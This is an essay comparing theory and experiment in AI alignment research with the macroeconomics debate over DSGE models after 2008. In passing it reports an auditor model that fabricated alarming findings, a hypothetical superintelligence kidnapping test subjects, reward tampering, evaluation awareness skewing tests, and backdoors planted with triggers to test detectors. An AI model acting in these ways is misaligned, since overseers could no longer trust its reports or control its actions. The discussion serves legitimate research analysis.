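# Formal theory and empirical research in AI alignment, compared with macroeconomics after 2008

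## The two disputes and the terms they use

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, including systems far more capable than their makers. Researchers disagree about how to do this. Some look for a mathematical theory of agents (roughly, things that choose actions in pursuit of goals) and try to prove theorems about how agents reason. Others run experiments on the AI models that companies have already built.

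Macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, has a related dispute with a longer history. Its standard models are also mathematical theories of agents, in this case households and firms, and the economists who relied on them did not foresee the financial crisis of 2008. Economists have since documented at length what they changed and what their critics thought of the changes. That record may hold lessons for alignment, depending on how alike the two cases are.

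### How a DSGE model works

Macroeconomists try to explain why output, jobs and prices rise and fall, to forecast them, and to work out what a change of policy would do. The policy question is the hardest because nobody can run a randomised trial on an actual economy, as Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt point out in *On DSGE Models* (2018), and no two historical episodes are exactly the same. So economists experiment on models. The leading kind is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which represents the whole economy and assumes that households and firms optimise over time, markets are in equilibrium and random shocks drive fluctuations.

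That is easier to take in with a small example. Sbordone, Tambalotti and colleagues (2010), in *Policy Analysis Using DSGE Models*, described one for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that tracks only GDP growth, inflation and the short-term interest rate. One "representative" household stands in for the entire population of the United States. It enjoys consumption, dislikes work, and plans its spending, working hours and saving from today into the indefinite future. A high real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) gives it a reason to save now and spend later. In the simplest version of the model, that reasoning boils down to one equation:

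$$y_t = E_t\,y_{t+1} - (i_t - E_t\,\pi_{t+1}) - \delta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of output in quarter $t$, so small changes in it can be read as percentages. The interest rate is $i_t$, next quarter's inflation is $\pi_{t+1}$, and $E_t$ marks what people expect as of quarter $t$. The last term, $\delta_t$, is a demand shock, a random change in how much the household cares about the future.

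If the real interest rate, quoted as an annual rate, rises by one percentage point and everyone expects the rise to last a single quarter, output falls by about a quarter of one percent. If everyone expects the rise to last four quarters, output falls by about one percent straight away, because people also expect low output in the next three quarters and that expectation lowers output now. Expectations have a large effect on output in these models, which is one reason central bankers are so careful about what they announce.

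The supply side consists of firms that set their own prices but can change them only occasionally. When demand is strong, firms must pay higher wages to get people to work longer hours. This increases their costs, and the firms that can raise their prices do so, taking into account the costs they expect before they can change prices again. The central bank follows a rule that raises the interest rate when inflation or output is above a baseline and lowers it when they are below. The new interest rate then feeds back into the household's equation. "Equilibrium" means that all these plans fit together every quarter, so that households buy exactly what firms make.

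Without shocks, this economy would follow a predictable path with no booms or recessions. All its fluctuations come from shocks to demand, productivity, firms' pricing power and the central bank's decisions. People in the model can't predict the shocks, but they know how probable they are. This assumption, called rational expectations, means that people's forecasts agree with the probabilities the model implies.

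In economics, *microfoundations* are derivations of economy-wide relationships from the decisions of individual households and firms. Macroeconomists did not always require them. In *Matching the Moment, But Missing the Point?*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Anton Korinek recalls that until the 1970s macroeconomists used equations based on relationships they had observed between economy-wide quantities. Robert Lucas then argued that such relationships can change when policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour (the Lucas critique). A model that starts from people's preferences and from technology ought to be more reliable when policy changes, since preferences and technology usually stay the same.

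Economists also fit DSGE models to data, so the models aren't pure theory. Sbordone and colleagues estimated theirs on US data from 1984 to the end of 2007, and it fits rather well. The standard deviation of GDP growth is 2.03 percent in both the model and the data, though the match for inflation is looser, at 1.41 percent in the model and 1.15 percent in the data. But the model assumes that financial markets run smoothly, and they acknowledged that the crisis had shown such assumptions "can fail miserably in some circumstances".

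Central banks use larger models of this kind. Before the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee meets, staff prepare a briefing book for its members. The staff rely partly on DSGE models to simulate scenarios, such as a fall in the price of oil, and to compare policy options. According to Christiano and colleagues, other users include the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the central banks of Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, Israel and the Czech Republic.

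### Alignment, agent foundations and prosaic alignment

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with their users' intentions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use a more demanding definition, calling a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

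Soares and Fallenstein illustrate how this could go wrong with a superintelligent system that is given the goal of curing cancer and steals resources and kidnaps test subjects to achieve it. Such a system might understand perfectly well what its designers meant. They observe that humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet use contraceptives anyway. Designers would have to build in the motivation to follow their intention as well as the ability to understand it.

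Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has since moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. MIRI announced their paper in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In July 2016 it retitled the paper, and the field, *agent foundations*, took its name from the new title. Agent foundations research seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, their reasoning and their goals, meant to hold for AI systems of any design.

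The case for formal theory starts from the limits of testing. A system smarter than its testers may end up in situations that nobody tested and find strategies that nobody imagined. So Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system should solve, and then of why this particular system can be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait until the system exists, but they argue that work on the first can start now.

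Their model for this is computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess play as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, so the idea was useless as a program. Yet every practical chess program approximates this search, and without the idea of the full search it's hard to say what the program is approximating. Before anyone had that idea, clever people could be badly wrong about whether a machine could play chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

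Soares and Fallenstein hope to do for intelligence in general what Shannon did for chess. Their open problems include how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove, and how it could trust the reasoning of an agent smarter than itself. The analogy is generous to their agenda because Shannon started with a precise definition of winning, and much of the agenda is an attempt to find the equivalent for an agent in the real world.

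In November 2016, Paul Christiano (a computer scientist, not the economist Lawrence Christiano who co-wrote *On DSGE Models*) proposed a different starting point. He argued that people might reach human-level AI by extending existing methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. The obvious candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. He called this "prosaic" AI and gave it a better than ten percent chance. *Prosaic alignment* is alignment research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's. Ten years later, that assumption looks likely to be right, since reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models.

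"Prosaic" does not mean "experimental". Christiano thought the shortage was of ideas, and that with the alignment proposals of the time, a researcher would have needed some good ideas before knowing which experiments to run. *Empirical alignment research* is alignment research whose main evidence is experiments on existing models. Its landmark from the same year is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote. *Concrete Problems* listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, such as systems that cause harmful side effects or exploit flaws in their reward.

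In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, and planned to split its time about evenly between this and its first agenda, on agents in the abstract.

### Three contrasts behind "theory against experiment"

The split in alignment that people often describe as theory against experiment involves several questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. One is whether the researcher uses mathematics or experiments. Another is whether the work is about agents in general or about the kind of system that companies train today. A third is whether the work is supposed to be useful soon or only once AI is much more capable.

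Agent foundations and work on assistance games are both mathematical and general. Agent foundations concerns agents of any kind and has long-run aims. Work on assistance games is closer to practical use, since it formalises how an AI assistant can learn what a person wants from incomplete evidence. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, lists it well apart from agent foundations.

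Mathematics about trained networks also fits poorly into "theory against experiment". Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, asked why reinforcement learning changes behaviour that nobody rewarded. Their formalism contains the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely it goes along with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. For example, if a model's correct answers are also its more flattering ones, rewarding correctness will make flattery more common too. They checked the equation on language models in training, and its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

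Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a similar framework, again tested on models. Its longer-term aim is to find out which training pressures make misaligned traits more common. *Physics of RL* is more speculative. It uses a toy model to study when training will favour systems that reason about how to get reward over systems that simply do well. In this model, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over.

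Experiments divide in the same way. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, which developers need to do before each release. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditor instead learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. OpenAI also experiments on current models, but to prepare for later ones. Its researchers studied how models come to reason about their own situation, before that reasoning becomes more consequential in more capable systems.

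Experiments that are relevant to every kind of agent are harder to find, and the best example comes from outside alignment. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a search algorithm for producing an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell were interested in how new kinds of sensor might evolve, but Soares and Fallenstein use the result to argue that any intelligent search in the real world may find cheats that a simplified model leaves out.

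| Method | Subject | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Any agent | Long-run | Soares and Fallenstein |
| Mathematics | Any agent | Near-term | Assistance games |
| Mathematics | Today's systems | Long-run | Apollo Research; *Physics of RL* |
| Mathematics | Today's systems | Near-term | Soubki and colleagues |
| Experiment | Any agent | Long-run | The evolved radio, as evidence about intelligent search |
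| Experiment | Any agent | Near-term | The evolved radio, as a study of sensors |
| Experiment | Today's systems | Long-run | OpenAI |
| Experiment | Today's systems | Near-term | Rosu and Wang |

Some of these placements are debatable, especially the near-term ones, and the two mathematical frameworks that researchers tested on models could reasonably count as experimental too. The rows are very unequal in size. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on improving current models by adjusting their outputs. That figure is rough because the compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader found invented titles in one entry.

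### Why compare the two fields

Macroeconomics is a useful comparison because its failure has already happened, and there is a record of the models economists were using before the crisis and what they did afterward. Alignment researchers are arguing about a failure that has not yet happened, the loss of control over a system more capable than its makers.

Agent foundations is the obvious counterpart to DSGE models, but an imperfect one. Although both are elegant and mathematical and start from idealised agents, economists fitted DSGE models to data and central banks used them to think about policy, and neither is true of agent foundations. In *Agent foundations*, a defence of the field by one of its researchers, Altair (2025) writes that "it's hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant". Altair's reasons are that the powerful agents in question did not exist yet and that existing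 models did not show the phenomenon. A critic replied that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and asked whether nothing in the theory applied to them. As for use, Soares and Fallenstein expected their theory to supply concepts for judging practical designs, even if it proved too idealised to build from.

In some ways DSGE models look more like the experimental side of alignment than the formal side. They matched the data that economists had, and institutions relied on them, but those data came from a period without a financial crisis on the scale of 2008. Experiments on today's AI models may share that weakness if the dangerous conditions have not yet arisen. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests. The comparison can therefore count against either camp, and it would be a mistake to decide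 beforehand which one it should count against more.

The consequences of failure also differ between the two fields. Christiano and colleagues reckon that a developed economy suffers a full-blown financial crisis two or three times a century. Economists are still there afterwards to revise their models. Soares and Fallenstein fear that a misaligned system smarter than humans could do catastrophic damage. If they are right, alignment researchers may not get the chance to learn from a failure as economists did.

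### A timeline of both disputes

| Date | Macroeconomics | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | The Lucas critique turns economists towards microfoundations | |
| 1982 | Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott publish a classic early DSGE model | |
| 1999 | Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist publish an influential DSGE model with obstacles to lending | |
| 2003–2007 | Economists fit DSGE models with slow-moving prices and wages to data | |
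| 2008 | Financial crisis; US interest rates reach zero in December | |
| 2010 | Sbordone and colleagues name finance as a key gap in DSGE models | |
| 2014 | | MIRI publishes its research agenda |
| 2015 | Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki publish a DSGE model of a run on lenders outside the regular banking system | |
| 2016 | | Amodei and colleagues list practical problems (June); MIRI adds a second agenda (July); Paul Christiano argues for work on prosaic AI (November) |
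| 2017–2018 | Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek criticise the DSGE approach; Christiano and colleagues reply | *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* appears |
| 2025 | | Altair defends agent foundations without experiments |
| 2026 | | Soubki and colleagues and Apollo Research publish mathematical accounts of how traits spread in training |

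## When a simplifying assumption is acceptable

An *idealisation* is an assumption that researchers know to be false and make in order to simplify a problem. For example, economists assume that a single household can stand in for the whole United States, and alignment theorists assume that a machine can follow every line of play in chess. Any theory of agents needs some idealisations to make progress, but it is often hard to tell from the assumption alone whether it is harmless or will ruin the theory.

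### Tractability and realism

People usually excuse a simplifying assumption by saying that the problem would be too hard without it. A problem is *tractable* to the extent that people can solve or test it, as posed, with the tools they have. An assumption is *realistic* to the extent that it matches the world.

Economists have often talked as if they had to choose between tractability and realism. *The Price of Virtue*, Cherrier's history of the idea of tractability, quotes an early statement of this view by the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson. She wrote in 1932 that there are two questions to ask about a set of assumptions, whether they are tractable and whether they correspond to the real world. She thought a manageable set was likely to be unreal, and that the choice depended on temperament. In her account, English economists were optimists and took the manageable set, while Continental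 economists were pessimists and took the realistic one. Robinson counted herself among the optimists, though she later changed her mind.

Ronald Coase quoted Robinson's remark at the start of his 1937 article on why firms exist, then claimed to have a definition of the firm that was both realistic and tractable. In principle, an assumption can be both. Unlike realism, tractability depends on the available tools, so a faster computer or new data can make a hopeless problem easy without making the assumptions any truer. An assumption can also be neither realistic nor tractable, and macroeconomics has an important example.

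Some simplifying assumptions make measurement possible. In the 1980s Robert Hall wanted to estimate how far firms' prices exceeded the cost of producing one more unit, a gap that nobody can observe directly. To do this, he assumed that productivity grew at a constant rate, although the evidence was against it. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, found that economics has made a good deal of its progress by later relaxing such assumptions.

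Sometimes nobody relaxes a simplifying assumption that its inventors meant to be temporary. It becomes a normal part of building models, and other approaches begin to look eccentric. Cherrier calls this a "tractability trap".

### Friedman's argument

Economists still use Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" to answer the charge that their assumptions are unrealistic. Friedman starts from the premise that a theory exists to predict the phenomena it is designed to explain, and should be judged by how well it predicts them.

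He then points out that no theory has fully realistic assumptions, because every theory leaves things out. The most we can ask is that the assumptions are close enough to the truth for the theory's purpose.

Friedman's other premise is that nobody can tell whether an assumption is close enough to the truth just by looking at it. His example is the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, not zero, but the formula still gives nearly the right time for a heavy ball dropped from a roof. It doesn't for a feather. If the ball is dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, the formula does noticeably worse than it did from the roof, even though the air up there is thinner and the assumption of a vacuum is therefore closer to the truth.

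Friedman concludes that the only way to find out whether a theory's assumptions are good enough is to see whether the theory predicts well, so checking the assumptions is not a separate test. He also argues that an important theory must have false assumptions, because it explains a great deal while ignoring most of the surrounding circumstances.

He applied this to theories about people with an example from billiards. An expert player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but we could predict the shots very well by treating the player *as if* they did, since someone who couldn't get roughly the same results would not be an expert. In the same way, firms behave as if they were calculating how to maximise profit, because firms that came nowhere near the maximum would tend to lose money and close.

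That version of the argument made the essay famous, but the philosopher Uskali Mäki thinks the essay itself is less clear. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, he describes it as a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can put together several different positions.

In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, Daniel Hausman (2012) objects to Friedman's step from the purpose of a theory to the way we test it. He compares a theory to a used car, which is good if it drives safely, economically and comfortably. By Friedman's reasoning, the only test of the car would be to drive it, and anything a mechanic found under the hood would be irrelevant. But buyers don't rely on a test drive alone, because it covers a few miles on one day and they want to know how the car will run next winter. We also use theories to guide us in new circumstances, where there is no record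 of predictions yet, so it makes sense to look at their parts.

Friedman partly answered this by saying that a statement of where a theory works is an essential part of the theory, and that scientists extend that statement as they gain experience. For falling bodies, a more general theory also accounts for air resistance and explains why the feather is different. But physicists arrived at that theory largely by trying to explain the simple formula's errors, so the errors had to come first. That is acceptable for feathers, but much less so if the first serious error is a financial crisis or the loss of control over an AI system.

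The billiards argument has a similar gap. Players become experts by taking thousands of shots and seeing where the balls go. Firms, too, get regular feedback on their ordinary prices. But financial crises are so rare that a bank ignoring them may outperform more careful rivals for decades. Selection therefore gives us little reason to expect people to behave as if they understood such rare events.

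### Three things an assumption can mean

The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought Friedman was wrong to treat all assumptions alike. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981), he distinguished three kinds and gave "the government has a balanced budget" as an example of a sentence that can express any of them.

An economist who assumes that the government balances its budget might mean that a deficit or surplus would make no real difference to the matter under study, which is a *negligibility assumption*. Or the economist might mean that the theory applies only to countries whose governments balance their budgets, which is a *domain assumption*. It may also be a *heuristic assumption*, a first step that makes the reasoning easier until the economist is ready to include deficits.

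Friedman's claim that important theories have unrealistic assumptions looks odd on all three readings. If the theory assumes that deficits are negligible, it is better when they are. If it covers only balanced budgets, it applies to fewer cases when balanced budgets are rarer. If the assumption is a first step, it is valuable mainly because of the steps that follow.

Musgrave also suspected that economists reinterpret an assumption as a different kind when it is criticized. Suppose a critic shows that deficits do matter. The economist replies that the theory was only about balanced budgets. The critic points out that hardly any government has one, and the economist says the assumption was only a first approximation. The equations have stayed the same, but what began as a claim about actual economies is now only a first step toward one. People may not notice this change if they haven't distinguished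 the three kinds of assumption.

Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, adds that whether something is negligible depends on the purpose as well as on the facts. Many macroeconomic models assume a closed economy, with no imports or exports. Foreign trade might be negligible for a rough forecast of domestic inflation but essential for a precise one. So it makes little sense to judge the assumption without knowing what the model is for.

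He also distinguishes idealisations that a modeller states from things that a modeller leaves out without saying so. Economists usually state that they are assuming a closed economy. They are more likely to leave out people's concern for fairness without mentioning it, which makes the omission harder for critics to challenge.

### Households that forecast everybody's wealth

A model with one representative household can't represent inequality, so since the late 1990s many economists have turned to *heterogeneous-agent models*, in which households differ. The households typically start out alike, but each has its own run of good and bad luck in earnings, and after some years a few are rich and others have almost nothing. Economists can check these models against data on individual households as well as national totals.

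Macroeconomists run into trouble when they combine heterogeneous agent models with rational expectations. Benjamin Moll of the London School of Economics thinks the combination has become untenable. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2024), he asks what a household in such a model would have to do before taking out a mortgage.

The household wants to know future wages and interest rates. It has no interest in how much money strangers have. In a model with a single representative household, the wage depends on two things, the total stock of capital $k_t$ and the level of productivity $z_t$:

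$$w_t = w^*(k_t, z_t)$$

Once households differ, total capital is no longer enough. Rich and poor households make different choices about work and saving, so wages and interest rates depend on how wealth is spread across the population. The equation becomes

$$w_t = w^*(G_t, z_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the entire distribution of wealth and income. A household with rational expectations knows this function. To forecast its own wage, it forecasts the wealth of everybody in the economy, which also means knowing how every other kind of household will save.

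A household with rational expectations can't forecast prices from today's prices alone, because the distribution of wealth also helps predict them. Two economies may have the same wage and interest rate today but different distributions of wealth, so their prices can diverge tomorrow.

To see what this costs, suppose that just ten numbers describe the distribution, such as the average wealth of each tenth of the population, and that each number can take 20 values. The economy then has

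$$20^{10} \approx 10^{13}$$

possible states, and the household needs a plan for every one of them. A computer that dealt with a million states a second would take about four months to go through them once, and solving the model means going through them many times. If the household instead forecast the wage and the interest rate directly, on the same grid, there would be $20^2 = 400$ states. And ten numbers make a crude description. Moll's own illustration is a histogram with 100,000 bars.

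Economists have found ways around this, not all of which use a grid. Some train neural networks to approximate the solution, which Moll calls an impressive advance but still extremely computationally intensive. Others assume that households track only a summary, such as average wealth. This takes far less computation, but Moll doubts that anybody forecasts interest rates from average wealth either.

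The commonest method is to approximate the model by straight lines around its normal state. This is quick because uncertainty about prices drops out of the calculation. Unfortunately, crises can drop out as well. Moll gives a simple process as a prototype of an economy that can fall into a slump:

$$dX = (X - X^3)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

$X$ is the condition of the economy, the first term is the direction in which it drifts, and the second is a random shock whose size depends on $\sigma$. The economy can settle at $X = 1$ (normal times) or $X = -1$ (a slump). If a very bad shock pushes it to $X = -0.5$, the drift is $-0.5 + 0.125 = -0.375$, so the economy sinks further towards the slump. If we replace the drift curve with a straight line that fits it at $X = 1$, the drift becomes $-2(X - 1)$, which is $+3$ at $X = -0.5$, so the economy returns to normal. The straight line is an excellent approximation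 close to normal times, but it gets the direction of the drift wrong in a crisis like this one.

The error can be large even without slumps. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Moll quotes Farmer and Toda's comparison of ways to solve a model of asset prices. The straight-line method put the return on stocks four percentage points above its true value.

Moll argues partly that the assumption is absurd. If the best economists with the best computers struggle to solve the household's problem, ordinary people aren't solving it when they apply for a mortgage. Friedman would not have been persuaded, since billiard players can't solve their equations either. But he also accepted that we should weigh any gain in accuracy against the effort required, and here economists are spending enormous effort on a forecast that nobody makes. Robinson's trade-off no longer holds, because the conventional assumption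 is unrealistic and also makes the problem harder.

### What rational expectations is good for

Rational expectations won over economists in the 1960s and 1970s partly because it made models easier to use. In John Muth's original example from 1961, farmers decide how much to plant a season before they sell. If they all expect a price 10 above normal, they will plant more, and the glut might push the price to 5 below normal. If they then expect 5 below normal, they will plant less, and the price will be 2.5 above normal. The only forecast that is right on average is the normal price. An economist who assumes that farmers expect the normal price doesn't need to measure their expectations or suppose that they keep making an expensive mistake they could easily correct.

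Moll quotes Thomas Sargent, who helped develop this approach, on the danger of giving it up. People can be wrong in infinitely many ways but right in only one, so without some restriction, economists could explain any event by choosing suitably mistaken beliefs.

Some theory also supports the assumption. If Muth's farmers forecast by averaging all the prices they have seen, their forecast gradually approaches the rational one. Economists have proved similar results for more complicated models, although the proofs need strong conditions and the learning can be very slow. Rational expectations may therefore describe markets reasonably well when people have had plenty of practice in them. In Musgrave's terms, this would make it a domain assumption, and a housing boom unlike any that buyers had lived through would lie outside the domain.

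Moll proposes that households in the models should forecast prices directly. He doesn't claim to know how they should do it ("I only know the problem, not the solution!"), but he sets three criteria for an answer.

A simplifying assumption should make the model easier to compute. This requirement excludes the standard versions of several popular theories of biased expectations. These theories start with the rational forecast and then distort it, so using them still requires computing that forecast.

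A simplifying assumption about expectations should also fit the evidence on what people believe. Surveys find that people disagree widely about the future, whereas under rational expectations everyone shares one view. The surveys need careful interpretation because people who have no idea how likely an event is tend to answer near 50 percent, which makes them appear to expect unlikely events.

Finally, beliefs in the model should respond to what happens in it. In stable conditions, people's price forecasts should stay fairly close to actual prices, and they should always change when policy does. A model that used last year's survey answers as fixed beliefs would be open to the Lucas critique.

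Moll suggests several possible replacements for rational expectations, including households that learn from experience by reinforcement learning, but he calls the case for them speculative. Economists who keep rational expectations can therefore say that critics have not yet agreed on a replacement. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the assumption in simple models, where it adds little computation, but a weaker one for large models, where it is the main computational burden.

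### How shared assumptions discipline a field and blind it

Anton Korinek, who sometimes builds DSGE models himself, argues that a research method becomes more useful to each researcher as more researchers adopt it, which would explain why a profession keeps using an assumption like this. His *Thoughts on DSGE Macroeconomics* (2015) describes how a common framework lets people understand one another's models and build on them bit by bit.

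Shared rules also prevent some bad arguments. An economist who assumes rational expectations, for example, can't recommend printing money for ever on the grounds that the public will never notice the inflation. And because DSGE models specify what households want, economists can use them to assess whether a policy would make those households better off, which they could not do with the models of the early 1970s.

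But the rules that make models comparable also affect what they can contain. Economists expect a respectable DSGE model to run over an infinite future, and the mathematics works well only if the economy keeps returning to a steady state, which draws attention away from anything that might destabilise the economy. Convenient mathematical forms often make the model economy efficient as a side effect, leaving government with nothing useful to do. And if a model treats unemployment as a voluntary cut in hours that everyone shares equally, recessions will appear to do little harm.

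Korinek is especially critical of how economists test these models. They choose statistics, such as how much output varies from quarter to quarter, and see whether the model reproduces them. They have no strong scientific reason to choose one set of statistics over another and no agreed measure of a good match, so readers often judge by eye. To get a match, modellers may also use values that studies of individuals contradict. For example, they typically assume that people's willingness to work responds to wages about ten times as strongly as it does in data on workers.

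Friedman advised judging a theory by its predictions, but somebody has to decide which predictions count. The standard test uses statistics that describe ordinary ups and downs in the economy, while financial crises are rare and extreme. A good model of crises might well fail that test, and a field that relied on it would reject the model.

Korinek argues that if all macroeconomists use the same method, they are likely to miss the same things. He doesn't show that a more varied profession would have seen the 2008 crisis coming, and he recommends no particular alternative to DSGE.

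### Alignment's idealisations

Alignment research has conventions of its own. Some theorists assume an agent with unlimited power to reason, or one that is separate from the world it acts on. Experimenters use small models to learn about large ones, and they deliberately train models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Each of these can be any of Musgrave's three kinds of assumption:

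| Idealisation | As a claim that something is negligible | As a limit on the domain | As a first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited reasoning | Limits on computing hardly change what a capable agent does | The theory covers only agents close to the ideal | Solve the ideal case, then add limits |
| Agent separate from its world | It hardly matters that the agent is part of the world | The theory covers only agents behind a secure boundary | Solve the separate case, then put the agent inside |
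| Small model for a large one | Size hardly changes the result | The result holds up to a certain size | Develop the method cheaply, then repeat it on large models |
| Model trained to misbehave | It hardly matters how the misbehaviour arose | The result covers only misbehaviour that researchers put there | Build the tools, then try them on misbehaviour nobody planned |

Both camps can move along these rows. A theorist may first present theorems as applying to all agents, then say they apply only to very powerful ones, and then say the point was always to clarify concepts. An experimenter can similarly retreat from "this is how AI systems behave" to "this is how our small model behaved" to "we were testing the method". The last position may be sensible in either case, but it justifies much less confidence about future AI systems than the first.

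Standard probability theory assumes unlimited reasoning, so an agent that is certain of the axioms of mathematics must also be certain of everything that follows from them. Such an agent would already know, for example, a digit of pi that no computer has ever reached. A real agent would do better to give each of the ten possible digits a one-in-ten chance until it had done the calculation. MIRI's work on logical induction is about how to make such guesses well.

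Assuming unlimited reasoning was an excellent first step for chess, because real programs approximate Claude Shannon's full search. The same assumption could be disastrous for the problem of supervising an AI system smarter than its supervisors. Supervisors with unlimited reasoning could check every consequence of everything the system proposed, so the theory would leave out the difficulty that real supervisors face. One could test whether the assumption is harmful in a given case by solving the problem for agents with increasing but always finite computing power, and seeing whether their behaviour approaches the ideal agent's. The ideal is misleading if their behaviour converges on something different.

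Moll's households are idealised in the same way. He draws a parallel with the computer scientists Javed and Sutton, who argue that a learning system usually faces a world vastly more complex than itself. It can't take in the world's whole state, let alone work out the best action for every possible state. Designers should therefore ask how a small agent can use limited resources well. This is an argument against starting from the unlimited agent at all, at least for anyone who wants to build something.

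In many mathematical models, the agent is separate from its world except for the observations it receives and the actions it sends out. This assumption is nearly true of a chess program but false of an AI agent that can edit files on the computer it runs on, and researchers on embedded agency try to do without it. The circuit that turned into a radio shows the risk on a small scale, because it picked up signals from computers in the room, and a simulation that left them out would have missed the most important thing about it.

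The assumption of separation does harm if a system can do better by going around the channels in the model, for instance by altering the record of its reward instead of earning it. A clear case of this in a system the theory was meant to cover would show that the error in the assumption is not negligible. Theorists could then restrict the theory to agents behind a secure boundary, but someone would have to show that the boundary was secure. That may be as hard as the original problem if the system is more capable than its builders.

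Researchers who study a small model in place of a large one assume that the result will hold for the large one. They can check this directly, up to a point, by repeating the experiment on models of several sizes. The assumption is harmful if the result weakens or reverses as the models grow, so that a safety method works on small models but fails on large ones. For example, Rosu and Wang's auditor, which learned to invent alarming findings, was a small model, so anyone who wants to apply the lesson to larger models should train some larger auditors.

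Experiments are limited because nobody can run them on a system that doesn't exist yet. Someone who dropped Friedman's ball only from roofs, even many roofs of different heights, would get consistent results but no sign of what happens from 30,000 feet. Knowing something about air resistance would help, which is one reason for experimenters to want a theory of *why* their results hold.

Researchers may train a model to misbehave only when it meets some trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then see whether a proposed safety test can find the problem. Because they planted the problem, they know the test should find it. With an ordinary model, a test that finds nothing might mean that the model is safe or that the test is useless.

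Deliberately training a model to misbehave may leave traces that misbehaviour of other origins lacks. A detection method that relied on those traces would score well in the laboratory and miss the cases that matter. Planted misbehaviour could also turn out to be harder to detect or remove than the natural kind, in which case researchers would worry too much. The remedy for both errors is to try the method on misbehaviour that nobody intended, some of which arises in ordinary training. Researchers could start with Rosu and Wang's auditor, which made things up though they hadn't intended it to.

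## Whether regularities survive a change of conditions

Someone who knows that a pattern holds, but not why, can't predict when it will stop holding. Macroeconomists had this problem in the 1970s. Robert Lucas's account of it, the Lucas critique, became their main reason for preferring models built from people's decisions to equations fitted to past data. Alignment researchers have a similar problem when they use tests of an AI model to predict how that model or a more capable successor will behave in real use.

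### Lucas's argument

In the early 1970s, economists advised governments with the help of large statistical models. They estimated equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices from past data, then fed in a hypothetical future policy and saw what came out. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote such a model as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ stands for policy and other outside influences, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that economists estimate, such as the fraction of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists changed $x_t$ and kept $\theta$ fixed. Lucas objected that $\theta$ describes people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. A new policy will change their expectations and so their decisions, which means $\theta$ will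 change too.

His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In past data unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and the big models implied that a government could keep unemployment down for good by accepting more inflation. Suppose that the true relationship, in percent, is

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $u$ is unemployment, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected. Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than expected. In Lucas's explanation, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't see what is happening to prices elsewhere. It partly mistakes general inflation for stronger demand for its product, so it produces more. If it had expected the inflation, it wouldn't have made the mistake.

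Now suppose that people have expected 2 percent inflation for years, while actual inflation has wobbled around that figure. An economist who plots the data will find

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - 2) = 6 - 0.5\,\pi$$

This equation fits perfectly, and it implies that 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent. A government that tries this will get 3 percent unemployment at first. But once people expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment returns to $5 - 0.5(6 - 6) = 5$ percent, while inflation is three times as high as before.

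More data from the same years would not have helped the economist, because the equation already fitted. Lucas conceded that the large models forecast the next few quarters well. He thought they did so because forecasters kept re-estimating the equations and adjusting them for recent errors. This works well for tracking a $\theta$ that drifts, but it doesn't show how $\theta$ will change under a policy nobody has tried.

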